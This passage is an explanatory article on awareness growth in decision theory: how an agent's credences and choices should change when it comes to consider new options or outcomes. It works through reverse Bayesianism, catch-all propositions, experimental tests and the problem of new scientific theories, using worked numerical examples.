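# How agents should act when they become aware of new options and outcomes

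## What it means for an agent's options and possibilities to grow

Awareness growth occurs when an agent starts to take into account an option or possible outcome it had not considered before. It is a topic in decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a government) should choose when it is unsure how its choices will turn out. Decision theorists usually start from complete lists of everything the agent can do and every way the world might be that matters to the choice, but hardly anyone has such lists. Scientists come up with new theories, buyers overlook clauses in long contracts, and people often say after choosing that they did not know there was another option. Computer scientists and economists have built formal models of the problem since the late 1980s. Philosophers of science had already studied a version of it when they asked how a new theory should change a scientist's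 confidence in the old ones.

### A moth, a cactus and a table

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) introduces the problem with a conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. She is currently trying to get rid of the prickly pear, a non-native cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it, or continue putting all her resources into uprooting the plants by hand. As she sees it, the choice depends only on whether the moth will eat the cactus, which she does not know.

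| | Moth eats the pear if released | Moth fails to eat the pear if released |
|---|---|---|
| **Release the moth** | Pear eradicated | Pear thriving, resources wasted |
| **Status quo** | Pear thriving | Pear thriving |

The rows are her options, the things she can choose to do, and together they form her menu. The columns are states, ways the world might be that she does not control. Each cell gives the outcome of one option in one state.

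To get from the table to a choice she needs two sets of numbers. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and credences must obey the laws of probability: if she has credence 0.9 that the moth would eat the pear, she must have credence 0.1 that it would not. A utility measures how much she values an outcome. Steele and Stefánsson supply those two credences but no utilities, so suppose that eradication is worth 10 to her, a thriving pear 0, and a thriving pear with wasted resources −2. The expected utility (EU) of an option is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by her credences:

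EU(release) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8

EU(status quo) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0

So she should release the moth. (The same credences serve for both rows because her decision has no bearing on whether this is the kind of moth that would eat the pear.)

Decision theorists defend these rules as requirements of consistency. An agent whose credences break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money no matter what happens. If an agent's ranking of options meets certain conditions, it matches a ranking by expected utility. One of these conditions is that if she ranks A above B and B above C, she also ranks A above C.

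The conservationist passes every one of these tests, and a modern reader still sees what she has left out. The moth might itself become a pest and eat native plants. She also had other things she could do, such as using a targeted chemical control. Either omission can overturn her answer. Suppose that a pest moth would cost her 40 units of utility, whatever happens to the cactus, and let p be her credence that the moth becomes one. Then

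EU(release) = 8.8 − 40p

and releasing the moth is worse than doing nothing new as soon as p exceeds 0.22. Or leave the pest aside and suppose that the chemical has an expected utility of 9. Then releasing the moth was the best option on her menu and still not the best thing she could have done. No amount of care with the original table would have turned up either fact.

The story is based on a real case. In the 1920s, people in Australia released a moth to control the prickly pear, and it eradicated the cactus. Other pest controls that Australians introduced turned out worse, so this success was partly luck.

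Steele and Stefánsson see closing this gap as the last stage of a long process in which decision theorists have treated fewer and fewer parts of a decision as given. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as fixed and let only the utilities differ from one agent to another. Leonard Savage in the 1950s and Richard Jeffrey in the 1960s let the credences differ too. All of them still assumed that the agent had the right list of states and outcomes.

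### Why ordinary learning does not fill the gap

A natural reply is that the conservationist will find out about the pest soon enough and can change her mind then. Bayesians, who model belief by credences, have a rule for changing one's mind, called conditionalisation. When an agent learns A for certain, and nothing stronger, her new credence in B should equal her old credence in B given A.

new P(B) = P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) > 0

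In a variant of the example, the conservationist expects to hear before she acts whether a drought is coming. Her credence that the moth would eat the pear is 0.6 given a drought and 0.9 given none. She thinks the two equally likely, so her present credence is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. If she then hears that there will be no drought, she moves to 0.9. She already had the possibilities and credences she needed for this step. The news only ruled out the possibilities in which there is a drought, and she rescaled her credences in the rest.

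Now suppose that what she gets is the sight of a moth settling on a native plant, and that it strikes her for the first time that the moth could become a pest. This gives her nothing to cross out. Say that she had silently assumed the moth to be harmless to everything except the cactus. Her possibilities were then X, "the moth eats the pear and does no other harm", and Y, "the moth fails to eat the pear and does no other harm". Her credence in "X or Y" was 1. Let Z be the possibility that the moth becomes a pest. Z is incompatible with both X and Y, so the laws of probability leave it a credence of 0. And for any A that she could learn by the rule,

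P(Z | A) = P(Z and A) / P(A) = 0 / P(A) = 0

because "Z and A" cannot be more probable than Z. Whatever she conditions on, Z stays at 0. Nor can she condition on Z itself, since that would mean dividing 0 by 0.

This argument depends on defining conditional credence as a ratio, which some theorists do not do. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, discuss a colonial governor in India who pays a bounty for dead cobras. Local people start breeding snakes for the money, many of the snakes escape, and the city ends up with more cobras than before. The governor, they suggest, was unaware that anyone might breed them. They model such an agent with a conditional probability system, which contains a separate set of credences for each body of evidence the agent might meet, including evidence to which the agent gave probability 0. Consistency rules tie these sets together.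 This allows a belief to rise from 0. But Halpern and colleagues do not derive the extra credences from the governor's initial ones. They treat them as the analyst's description of how he will react, which he need not anticipate, so he cannot use them to work out what he ought to believe after the surprise.

### What counts as being aware

Steele and Stefánsson define an agent as aware of a possibility in a decision situation if and only if she could factor it into the decision at that moment, "without either further evidence gathering or reflection". This definition covers two kinds of unawareness. Early industrialists could not weigh the greenhouse effect because scientists had not yet conceived of it. Someone choosing a career may know that jobs affect health but not think of it when deciding. The conservationist falls somewhere between the two, because she has the concepts of a moth and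 a pest but has not put them together.

The definition counts people as unaware even if they would have spotted the problem after a minute's thought. This breadth seems right for decisions, because if a possibility plays no part in a choice, it makes no difference to the choice whether the agent lacked the concept or was merely distracted. One could object that some of these cases are carelessness rather than unawareness, and Steele and Stefánsson allow that people with other purposes may want a stricter notion. The definition also makes awareness relative to a decision. The conservationist might think of pests at once if asked about a beetle, but still be unaware of the possibility of pests while deciding about the moth.

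Unawareness differs from uncertainty. In *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), an agent who is uncertain about an event can conceive of it but does not know whether it obtains, while for an unaware agent the event is not "present to mind" at all. The conservationist is uncertain whether the moth will eat the pear, but she has never considered whether it will become a pest, so she is unaware of that possibility rather than uncertain about it.

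It also differs from not knowing a probability. Schipper's *Unawareness* (2014) extends the old distinction between risk and ambiguity to include unawareness. Under risk, the agent conceives of all the relevant possibilities and can assign them probabilities. Under ambiguity, she conceives of them all but has trouble assigning probabilities. Under unawareness, she cannot conceive of them all. If field trials had shown that such moths eat prickly pear nine times in ten, the conservationist would face a risk. If nobody had ever tested the moth, she might face ambiguity. Better trials or a more cautious rule for choosing under ambiguity would help with those problems, but neither would add the missing pest to her table unless something in the trials happened to bring it to mind.

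The distinction that people most often miss is between being unaware of something and giving it credence 0. The argument about Z treated the two alike, which is convenient but not quite accurate. Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, shows how they come apart in behaviour. Someone is buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit, and can choose among three contracts that are otherwise identical:

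- under contract 1, the buyer bears the cost of any lawsuit;
- under contract 2, the seller bears it;
- under contract 3, the seller bears it, and the buyer pays the seller extra if no lawsuit comes.

A buyer certain that there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but avoids contract 3 because of the extra payment. A buyer certain that there will be one is indifferent between 2 and 3 but avoids 1. A buyer who missed the clauses about lawsuits and never considers the possibility is indifferent among all three. No assignment of credences can produce that last pattern, since a lawsuit and its absence cannot both have probability 0. So when the conservationist fails to consider that the moth may become a pest, she also fails to consider that it may not. Strictly speaking, she has no credence in Z, and an onlooker assigns the 0 for her.

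Being unaware of a possibility differs in practice from being certain that it is false, because a question alone can make an unaware agent reconsider. If someone who is certain that the moth is harmless is asked whether she has thought about pests, she can say yes and carry on. Someone who never thought about pests may have to start her deliberation again, although the question gave her no evidence about moths. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) study a buyer in this position, such as a government ordering a new weapon system, who has not thought of some of the costs that a contractor might have. The contractor can change the terms on offer by mentioning those costs.

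There is a deeper reason why one cannot treat unawareness as an extreme case of not knowing. Economists usually represent an event as a set of states, and Schipper sets out a short proof, due to Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, that in the standard model of this kind nobody is ever unaware of anything. It rests on four assumptions:

- an agent who is unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it;
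- she never knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it;
- if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it;
- she knows whatever is true in every state.

Suppose the conservationist is unaware of the pest possibility, and call this fact about her F. By the third assumption, she is also unaware of F, so by the first, she does not know that she does not know F. But by the second, she does not know F in any state. "She does not know F" is therefore true in every state, so by the fourth, she knows that she does not know F, which is a contradiction. One can dispute the assumptions, and the fourth is a strong one for real people. Many economists have instead given up the single fixed set of states and let the set vary with what the agent is aware of.

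### Two kinds of growth and three questions

An agent's awareness grows by refinement when possibilities it already considered split into finer ones, and by expansion when it adds a possibility incompatible with all those it considered before. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* illustrates both with someone guessing at a friend's politics. If the guesser sorts people into left and right and then learns to ask whether they are libertarian or authoritarian, each old category splits in two, which is refinement. If the categories were liberal, centrist and conservative, adding "leftist" as a fourth is expansion.

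It is not always obvious whether an agent's possibilities have been refined or expanded. If the conservationist's original columns left open whether the moth would do other harm, the thought that it might be a pest refines them. If she had silently assumed that it would do no other harm, as in the argument about Z, the same thought expands her possibilities. De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesians can treat every case as refinement if they assume the agent starts with a proposition meaning "none of the above".

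However one classifies the change, the conservationist has to decide what to believe now. She needs a credence that the moth will become a pest, and she needs to know whether the new thought should also change her old credence of 0.9. Pettigrew illustrates the difficulty by listing the four categories for Jan's politics with a question mark under each, including the three that had credences before.

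She could not have planned beforehand for a pest she had not thought of. But if earlier releases of foreign species had gone wrong in ways nobody expected, she might have suspected that her table was incomplete, and perhaps begun with a small trial or kept some money back.

The last question is whether the conclusions she had already reached still hold. "Releasing the moth is best" was correct for two options and two states, but it may not be once she becomes aware of a third option, or of a state in which the moth eats the wrong plants.

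## Renting or buying a flat when new possibilities come to mind

A tenant hears that her rent might go up and wonders whether to buy a flat instead. Her main concern is to make ends meet, and at first she thinks only about the rent. Steele and Stefánsson use her decision to show both kinds of awareness growth in a case small enough to write out in full.

| | Flat available at a higher rent | Flat available at the same or a lower rent |
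|---|---|---|
| **Rent** | Rents, rent higher | Rents, rent same or lower |
| **Buy** | Buys, rent higher | Buys, rent same or lower |

Then she realises that the landlord might sell the flat, which would leave her with nowhere to live if she were still renting. Neither column covers this, so she adds a third, and her possibilities have expanded. She then hears that the central bank may raise interest rates, which would make buying more expensive. Rates could rise or not whatever the landlord does, so she divides each case she already has into one with higher rates and one without. This is a refinement, because it adds no case outside the existing three columns.

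### Telling refinement from expansion by counting

Steele and Stefánsson turn this contrast into a test. They start from the basic propositions the agent is aware of, meaning those with no "and", "or" or "not" in them. The tenant begins with four: "I rent", "I buy", "the rent is higher" and "the rent is the same or lower".

A possibility is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every basic proposition. Four propositions allow 2⁴ = 16 assignments, but the tenant regards most of them as inconsistent. She must either rent or buy and cannot do both, and the rent must be either higher or not higher. This leaves four possibilities, the four cells of her table. The length of a possibility is the number of propositions it makes true, so "Rent & Rent higher" has length 2.

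| Stage | Basic propositions | Assignments | Consistent possibilities | Length of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent level only | 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Owner may sell | 5 | 32 | 6 | 2 |
| Interest rates may rise | 7 | 128 | 12 | 3 |

Growth is pure expansion if the agent ends up with more possibilities and none of them is longer than before. It is pure refinement if she ends up with more and at least some are longer. The thought of a sale takes the tenant from four possibilities to six without lengthening any, so it is an expansion. The thought of interest rates doubles the six to twelve and adds a third fact to each. (Steele and Stefánsson's own table has nine at this stage, because they let interest rates matter only if she buys.)

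The test can misclassify mixed cases. If the tenant thinks of the sale and the interest rates at the same time, she goes from four possibilities of length 2 to twelve of length 3. Taken literally, the test classes this as pure refinement, although the sale is as new to her as before. One has to add the two separately to get the right answer.

As with the conservationist's moth, the result also depends on how the agent first described her possibilities. Steele and Stefánsson accept this dependence on language because they aim to model the world as the agent sees it.

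### A column for everything else

Philosophers more often treat a proposition as a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. The tenant is then certain from the start that one of these worlds is the real one. Some of them contain a sale, so her possibilities already include it before she thinks of it. The usual repair, which de Canson recommends, is to add a "none of the above" proposition, known as a catch-all. The tenant's first table would then have a third column headed "???", for any other way the landlord might affect where she lives. When she thinks of the sale, she splits that column into "the owner sells" and "other ways I have not thought of", which is a refinement. Philosophers of science such as Abner Shimony and John Earman had already used catch-alls to stand for theories that nobody had yet proposed.

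Steele and Stefánsson object that the tenant could not understand such a column. "Everything else" means all possibilities except the ones already listed, so she would have to understand the full set to understand what is left. But by assumption there are possibilities she cannot articulate, and it may not even be coherent to speak of the set of all possibilities.

One reply is that people often have credences in vague propositions. The tenant can believe that something will go wrong with the flat without being able to say what, and it seems wise for her to allow for things she has missed. Steele and Stefánsson grant this, and they use a more modest "subjective" catch-all for agents who suspect they have missed something. But they insist that a proposition covering a wide range of mishaps is different from one covering all the other ways the world might be.

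A defender of the catch-all could reply that the tenant needs no idea of the whole, only the word "not". That works in ordinary English but not in Steele and Stefánsson's model, where "not A" means all the possibilities she recognises except those in which A is true. She takes her two columns to be exhaustive, so "neither column" is a contradiction for her. Whether this counts against the catch-all or the model is open to dispute.

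Another reply is that the catch-all belongs to the theorist's description of the tenant. She never thinks about this extra column and implicitly gives it credence 0, but the theorist can see it. Steele and Stefánsson answer that this describes her reasoning from a wiser person's point of view. They want to know what she herself should believe, and the extra column is unnecessary for that. Splitting the column also cannot give the sale a positive credence, because if the whole column has credence 0, so does every part of it.

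If the tenant gives the "???" column a positive credence, say 0.2, she can move some or all of it to the sale and leave her other credences unchanged. But she would have had to decide beforehand how good or bad renting would be under "???". The catch-all is reasonable for someone who already suspects that she has missed something. This tenant doesn't, so her credence in the sale has to come out of her existing credences.

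### Keeping the old ratios

Suppose her credence is 0.6 that the rent will be higher and 0.4 that it will be the same or lower. Renting is worth 4 to her at the higher rent and 10 otherwise, and buying is worth 6 whatever the landlord does.

EU(rent) = 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.4

EU(buy) = 6

She should go on renting. Then it occurs to her that the owner might sell. If that happened, renting would be worth 0 and buying would still be worth 6. She now needs credences for three possibilities instead of two.

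The best-known rule for this step comes from two economists, Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. It leaves the ratios between old credences as they were. In Steele and Stefánsson's formulation, let P be the credences before the growth and P⁺ the credences after it. Then for any two basic propositions A and B that are inconsistent with each other and that both had positive credence,

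P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

The tenant thought a higher rent was 1.5 times as likely as the alternative, and she should still think so. If she now gives the sale a credence of 0.20, she should divide the remaining 0.80 in the ratio 3 to 2, giving 0.48 to a higher rent and 0.32 to the alternative.

| | Rent higher | Rent same or lower | Owner sells | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence before | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | |
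| Credence after | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 | |
| **Rent** | 4 | 10 | 0 | 6.4 before, 5.12 after |
| **Buy** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 before, 6 after |

So she should buy. Her choice has flipped although she has learned nothing about how the two rent levels compare.

The rule gets its name because it runs conditionalisation backwards. If she later gets a promise from the owner not to sell, and is sure it will hold, she conditionalises on no sale. Her credence in a higher rent then returns to its original value, 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.6.

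The rule fails if it is not restricted to inconsistent propositions. Suppose the tenant also wonders about new neighbours and thinks noisy ones twice as likely as quiet ones, so her credences are 2/3 and 1/3. The thought of a sale gives her no reason to change these. Before she thinks of a sale, the ratio of her credence in "noisy neighbours" to her credence in "higher rent" is 0.67 / 0.60, or about 1.1. Afterwards it is 0.67 / 0.48, or about 1.4. This change is reasonable because both propositions could be true together and only "higher rent" lost credence to the sale.

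The rule does not supply the figure of 0.20. If s is her credence in the sale, the rule multiplies each old credence by 1 − s, and the expected utility of renting becomes 6.4 × (1 − s). This is below 6 when s exceeds 0.0625. With a credence of 0.05 in the sale she should rent, and with 0.10 she should buy. The rule allows both credences, so her decision depends on a number that she has to find some other way.

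Considering interest rates can change her mind back. Suppose she now sees that buying is worth 7 if rates stay the same but only 2 if they rise, and let r be her credence in a rise. Then the expected value of buying is 7 − 5r, which is less than 5.12 when r is above about 0.38. The ratios among her old credences again stay fixed. Her choice changes because she had been treating two possible outcomes of buying as one.

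### The preferences behind the rule

Karni and Vierø work from choices to beliefs. They state conditions on what an agent prefers and prove that she meets them exactly when she maximises expected utility and keeps the old ratios. The things she ranks are acts, each of which attaches a lottery with known odds to every state. (They build the states themselves out of the available acts and their consequences.)

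At each level of awareness, she must satisfy five standard conditions for expected utility:

- she can compare any two acts, and her ranking is transitive;
- no act is infinitely better or worse than another;
- if she mixes each of two acts with the same third act in the same proportion, her ranking of the two does not change;
- putting a better lottery in a state she considers possible makes an act better;
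- she is not indifferent among all acts.

Further conditions link her preferences before and after her awareness grows. Under invariant risk preferences, she ranks lotteries over the old consequences as she did before. Under awareness consistency, extending two old acts to the new states so that both give the same result there does not change how she ranks them. For refinement, projection consistency means that she ranks two acts that differ on certain old states as she ranks two acts that differ in the same way on the blocks of finer states that replaced those old states.

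Awareness consistency is what fixes the ratios. Offer the tenant two bets, with payoffs in units of utility. Bet A pays 2 if the rent is higher, and bet B pays 3 if it is the same or lower. Before she thinks of the sale she is indifferent, because 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. Now extend both bets so that they pay nothing if the owner sells. Since they agree on the new state, she must still be indifferent, and so

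P⁺(higher) × 2 = P⁺(same or lower) × 3

which makes the ratio 1.5 as before. One can construct such a pair of bets for any two old states. Renting and buying are different, because they do not agree on the new state: if the owner sells, one is worth 0 and the other 6. Awareness consistency therefore does not apply to that pair, and her preference between them can change.

The condition is plausible if the thought of a sale has no bearing on the rent, since the tenant then seems to have no reason to start preferring one bet to the other. But an owner who is thinking of selling might be short of money, and so might be more likely to raise the rent. A tenant who reasons like this will now prefer bet A, and it is not obvious that she is mistaken. Steele and Stefánsson reject the rule as a general requirement of rationality because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones, though they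 allow that the rule may be defensible in the restricted models its supporters use.

Dominiak and Tserenjigmid proved in 2018 that the condition of invariant risk preferences is unnecessary because the other conditions imply it (reported in Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020, *Reverse Bayesianism*).

Karni and Vierø apply the same formula to possibilities that the agent could conceive of but had ruled out. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors had never connected the water with the disease. An agent who learns of such a link moves credence to states that had none, taking it proportionally from the other states. The formula therefore treats someone who was certain that a thing could not happen the same way as someone who had never thought of it, even though the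 two behave differently before the discovery.

### Doing without expected utility

Many experiments have found that people do not maximise expected utility, but Karni and Vierø (2013) show in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism* that the rule does not require agents to do so. They assume only that the agent is probabilistically sophisticated, meaning that she uses her credences to work out the chances of each consequence under each option, and then ranks these lotteries in some way that favours better chances of better consequences. She need not average utilities and may, for instance, put extra weight on avoiding disappointment.

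They also weaken the condition that links the two levels of awareness, so that it covers only comparisons between a bet on a single state and a lottery with known odds, both with the best and worst consequences as prizes. Before the tenant thinks of the sale, she is indifferent between a bet that wins a prize if the rent is higher and a lottery ticket with a 60 per cent chance of the same prize. To extend the comparison, suppose that if the owner sells, she gets the 60 per cent ticket whichever option she chose. The bet now wins with probability 0.48 + 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.60, the same as the ticket. She is therefore still indifferent, which she would not be if she had changed the ratio.

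The two theories differ over some choices. Karni and Vierø imagine an agent who prefers an option that always gives a middling result to one that gives either the best result or the worst. She then discovers a further state in which both options give the worst result. Under the earlier conditions, she must still prefer the first option, because both options give the same result in the new state. But she may have preferred it because it ruled out the worst result. Since it no longer does, she may now prefer to gamble on the second option, and the weaker conditions allow her to switch.

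Under both theories, the ranking of the old options stays the same when an agent discovers a new one. Each old state splits into finer states according to what the new option would lead to, and the credences of these finer states add up to the credence of the old state. Each old option has the same consequence in all the finer states that come from a given old state, so its expected utility doesn't change. The new option may be better than all the old ones.

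### When a discovery also rules something out

Discoveries often rule out old possibilities as well as adding new ones. Karni and colleagues give the example of an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without it he cannot compete next month but will be ready within the year. With it, he thinks he has an even chance of competing next month, and that if he can't, he will still be ready within the year. Then he discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will need rehabilitation, which rules out competing next month and adds a possibility he hadn't considered, that he will never compete again.

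The original theory assumed that every state the agent once thought possible would remain possible. To allow for states dropping out, Karni and colleagues restrict awareness consistency to acts that agree both on the states that drop out and on the new ones. The ratios between the agent's credences then hold among the states that survive. Suppose the tenant gave credence 0.6 to a higher rent, 0.3 to the same rent and 0.1 to a lower one, and her discovery about the owner's plans adds the sale and excludes a lower rent. If she gives the sale 0.20, she divides the other 0.80 in the ratio 2 to 1, giving about 0.53 to a higher rent and 0.27 to the same rent. The rule has no effect in the athlete's case, because only one of his two original possibilities survives and there is no ratio to preserve.

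The generalisation lets an old credence fall to 0 but does not let it fall a little relative to the others. Karni and colleagues defend this by saying that evidence can refute a hypothesis but can at most support one. This defence seems insufficient, since evidence can also count against a hypothesis without refuting it. For example, the tenant may come to think a lower rent less likely, given what she now suspects about the owner, without ruling it out.

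They also raise a question of timing. The athlete could first take in the new possibility and only later work out that he cannot compete next month. He would end up with the same credences, but if he had to decide in between, he might still take the drug.

### How much credence should the new possibility get?

Karni and Vierø do not regard the missing probability as a special weakness of their theory, because standard Bayesian theory also tells an agent only how to change her credences, not which ones to start with. If her choices reveal how likely she thinks the new state is, they also reveal the rest of her credences. This is a fair defence of a theory of consistency, but it is little help to a tenant who has just thought of the sale and does not know how likely to consider it.

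It also makes the theory hard to test from people's choices. According to *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021), Chambers and Hayashi showed in 2018 that when an agent discovers a new consequence, the theory makes no unique prediction about her choices among the options she really has. If the tenant buys, she may have kept the ratio and given the sale a probability of 0.20, or abandoned the ratio and given it some other probability. An observer would have to offer her bets on the rent to find out which she did.

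Chakravarty and colleagues supply part of what is missing by assuming that the outcomes of different options are statistically independent. Suppose an agent has two options and thinks the second will turn out well with credence 0.6 and badly with credence 0.4. She had never considered that the first could turn out badly, but now gives that a credence of 0.2. Keeping the old ratio splits the other 0.8 into 0.48 for "both well" and 0.32 for "first well, second badly". Independence then splits the 0.2 in the same ratio, with 0.12 for "first badly, second well" and 0.08 for "both badly". The assumption doesn't determine the 0.2 itself, which she still has to supply. It also isn't always reasonable. Whether fracking pollutes groundwater probably has little to do with whether imported liquefied gas explodes, but the risks of catching HIV from a shared needle and from unprotected sex both depend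 on how common the virus is.

One can sometimes get the number itself from past experience. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable Under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies an agent who observes one thing after another and cannot name the kinds she has not yet seen, but can ask how likely it is that the next will be of a new kind. After T observations with k kinds so far, one family of rules gives

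P(next is new) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

P(next is of known kind j) = (nⱼ − α) / (T + θ)

where nⱼ is the number of times she has seen kind j. The larger θ is, the more she expects novelty at the outset, and the larger α is, the more each novelty leads her to expect others. With α = 0 and θ = 1 this is a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838.

Suppose the tenant asks five earlier tenants how their leases ended, and three report a higher rent and two the same or a lower one. By De Morgan's rule, her credences for the next lease are 3/6 for a higher rent, 2/6 for the same or a lower one, and 1/6 for something new. The sixth lease then ends because the owner sells. Her credences become 3/7 for a higher rent, 2/7 for the same or a lower one, 1/7 for a sale, and 1/7 for something new. The ratio between the first two is still 3 to 2, and Schipper proves that the whole family of rules preserves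 such ratios. A rule about novelty that Kuipers proposed in 1973 looks sensible but does not preserve them.

This is the most definite answer available, but it suits an agent who sees many similar cases and already expects surprises, unlike the tenant, who had one flat and expected no surprises.

### Laboratory tests with a second urn

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, ran what they believe are the first experiments on whether people keep the old ratios when something unforeseen happens. In the main one, 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn of balls marked with prizes. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but the participants weren't told the proportions. They estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell the chance to draw a ball.

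The experimenters then brought out a second urn and had one ball drawn from it, which showed a prize of either 15 or 375 tokens. They tipped the urn's 15 balls into the first urn and asked for all the estimates again. The true proportions went from 40 and 60 per cent to 32, 48 and 20 per cent, which happen to be the same as the tenant's numbers.

Some participants were told at the start that the urn contained "two and only two prizes", while others were told that new balls might be added at any point. If people keep the old ratios, their estimate for 80 tokens divided by their estimate for 190 should not change.

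| Warned of new balls? | New prize | Participants | Size of average change in ratio | Corrected p-value | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 15 | 75 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 14.76 |
| No | 375 | 75 | 0.039 | 1.000 | 6.57 |
| Yes | 15 | 93 | 0.016 | 1.000 | 9.72 |
| Yes | 375 | 100 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 16.35 |

The true ratio was about 0.67, so these changes are small. A p-value below 0.05 counts against the rule, and a Bayes factor above 3 counts strongly in its favour. The result for the last group is mixed, and Becker and colleagues suggest that many people in it shifted slightly in the same direction. On average, participants lowered their estimates for both old prizes, so they had not simply repeated their earlier answers. Scores on a reasoning test made no difference to how closely people followed the rule.

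Individual responses varied a good deal, however. Among the 150 people who had no warning, 55 raised the ratio, 60 lowered it and only 35 kept it constant. Most of the changes were small and went in both directions, so the rule describes the group better than it describes most of its members.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, the participants watched the new balls go in and knew that nobody had touched the old ones, so simple arithmetic gave them a reason to keep the ratio. The tenant has no such assurance about her landlord. Second, people who have heard that there are only two prizes may have considered a third and ruled it out, rather than being unaware of it. Becker and colleagues count an outcome as unforeseen in either case, and Karni and Vierø's formula covers both, but the experiment is better evidence about beliefs that start at 0 than about possibilities people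 have never thought of.

It does give some evidence about the number that the rule leaves out. Before the second urn appeared, participants on average left no probability for a prize they had not seen. Afterwards, only some of those who had been warned left any for another new prize. In a second experiment, people drew marbles from a digital urn without knowing which colours were possible, and stated directly how likely "any other possible color" was. On the whole, they again kept the ratios. They thought further new colours less likely as they drew more marbles or found more new colours, but about a third still expected an unseen colour after the last draw. Under Schipper's rules with α above 0, by contrast, drawing a new colour makes further new colours more likely than drawing an old colour again does.

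*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the research, reports that people kept the old ratios when the new situation contained parts of the old one. But when the change might have replaced the old situation altogether, they eventually gave up their earlier beliefs and formed completely different ones. A tenant who sees the sale as one more thing that could happen is in the first position. If the sale makes her think she has misjudged her landlord from the start, she is closer to the second, and her old credences about the rent are a poor guide.

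## A film, a coin and a new physical theory

The tenant could keep the ratio between her credences about the rent as long as a possible sale gave her no evidence about the rent. But a new thought is often relevant to an old question. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone deciding whether to see a film at her local cinema, which is showing only films in French or German that day. She expects either a thriller or a comedy. Then she realizes that her French and German are poor, so her enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is. She knows the owner is simple-minded, so she expects simple language, which she associates with thrillers. This makes her more confident that the film is a thriller.

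Steele and Stefánsson give no numbers, so suppose that she started with credence 0.5 in each genre. She now has credence 0.8 in simple language, and her credence in a thriller is 0.7 given simple language and 0.3 given difficult language. Then

P⁺(thriller) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

P⁺(comedy) = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38

Under reverse Bayesianism, the rule that awareness growth leaves the ratios between old credences unchanged, she would have to keep her credence at 0.5 for each. She can't do this without giving up another belief, because her credence in a thriller in simple language is already 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is more than 0.5. Yet nothing has happened to make her doubt her beliefs about the owner or about thrillers.

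Her awareness has grown by refinement, since every old possibility splits in two. The rule might have seemed safest here, because she doesn't have to assign credence to anything outside the old possibilities.

One could object that she is only correcting a mistake, since she already knew the owner and so had this evidence all along. Steele and Stefánsson accept this description but still think the case counts against the rule. She noticed the mistake only because of the new thought, and it would be strange to require her to preserve a ratio that she now thinks was wrong.

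### A theory nobody had considered

Steele and Stefánsson's most prominent example comes from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of Einstein's special theory of relativity, but they could ask whether people moving at different speeds would measure the same speed of light. The theory implies that they would, so it changed physicists' confidence in claims they had been able to consider long before.

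In an invented example, a physicist who assumes that Newton's theory is true has credence 0.9 that the measured speed of light varies with the observer's motion and 0.1 that it does not. When she hears of relativity, she gives it credence 0.4, but her credences conditional on Newton's theory stay at 0.9 and 0.1.

| | Newton's theory | Special relativity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured speed varies** | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
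| **Measured speed is the same** | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The ratio of her credences in the two old claims falls from 9 to about 1.2. If she had kept it at 9, her credence in "the same" would have stayed at 0.1. Since relativity implies "the same", she could not have given relativity a credence above 0.1, however promising she found it.

Philosophers of science call a broader form of this difficulty the problem of new theories, a name that goes back to Clark Glymour's work of 1980. Part of the problem is explaining where a new theory's credence comes from. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that*, gives the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. If physicists had divided all their credence among the older theories, its credence would have stayed at 0, like that of the conservationist's pest.

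Shimony's 1970 catch-all would leave room for such theories. But according to de Canson, Shimony and most later writers doubted that anyone could say how probable the catch-all is. To weigh a theory against the evidence, a scientist asks how likely that evidence would be if the theory were true. This is hard to answer for "some theory that no one has thought of". Shimony concluded that scientists should calculate probabilities only within a particular investigation, relative to the hypotheses it covers. In 1990, Wesley Salmon likewise advised them to compare the theories they have, without calculating a probability for the catch-all.

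This is a sensible way to compare Newton's theory with its known rivals. But it leaves open how the probabilities in one investigation should relate to those in the next, after someone adds a new theory to the list. John Earman pointed out in 1992 that observations, conversations and even dreams constantly bring up new possibilities, so scientists would face that question all the time.

### Keeping only the conditional credences

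The physicist did hold something fixed. Given Newton's theory, her credence that the measured speed varies is 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9, as before. Steele and Stefánsson call the general form of this idea Awareness Rigidity. For every old proposition A,

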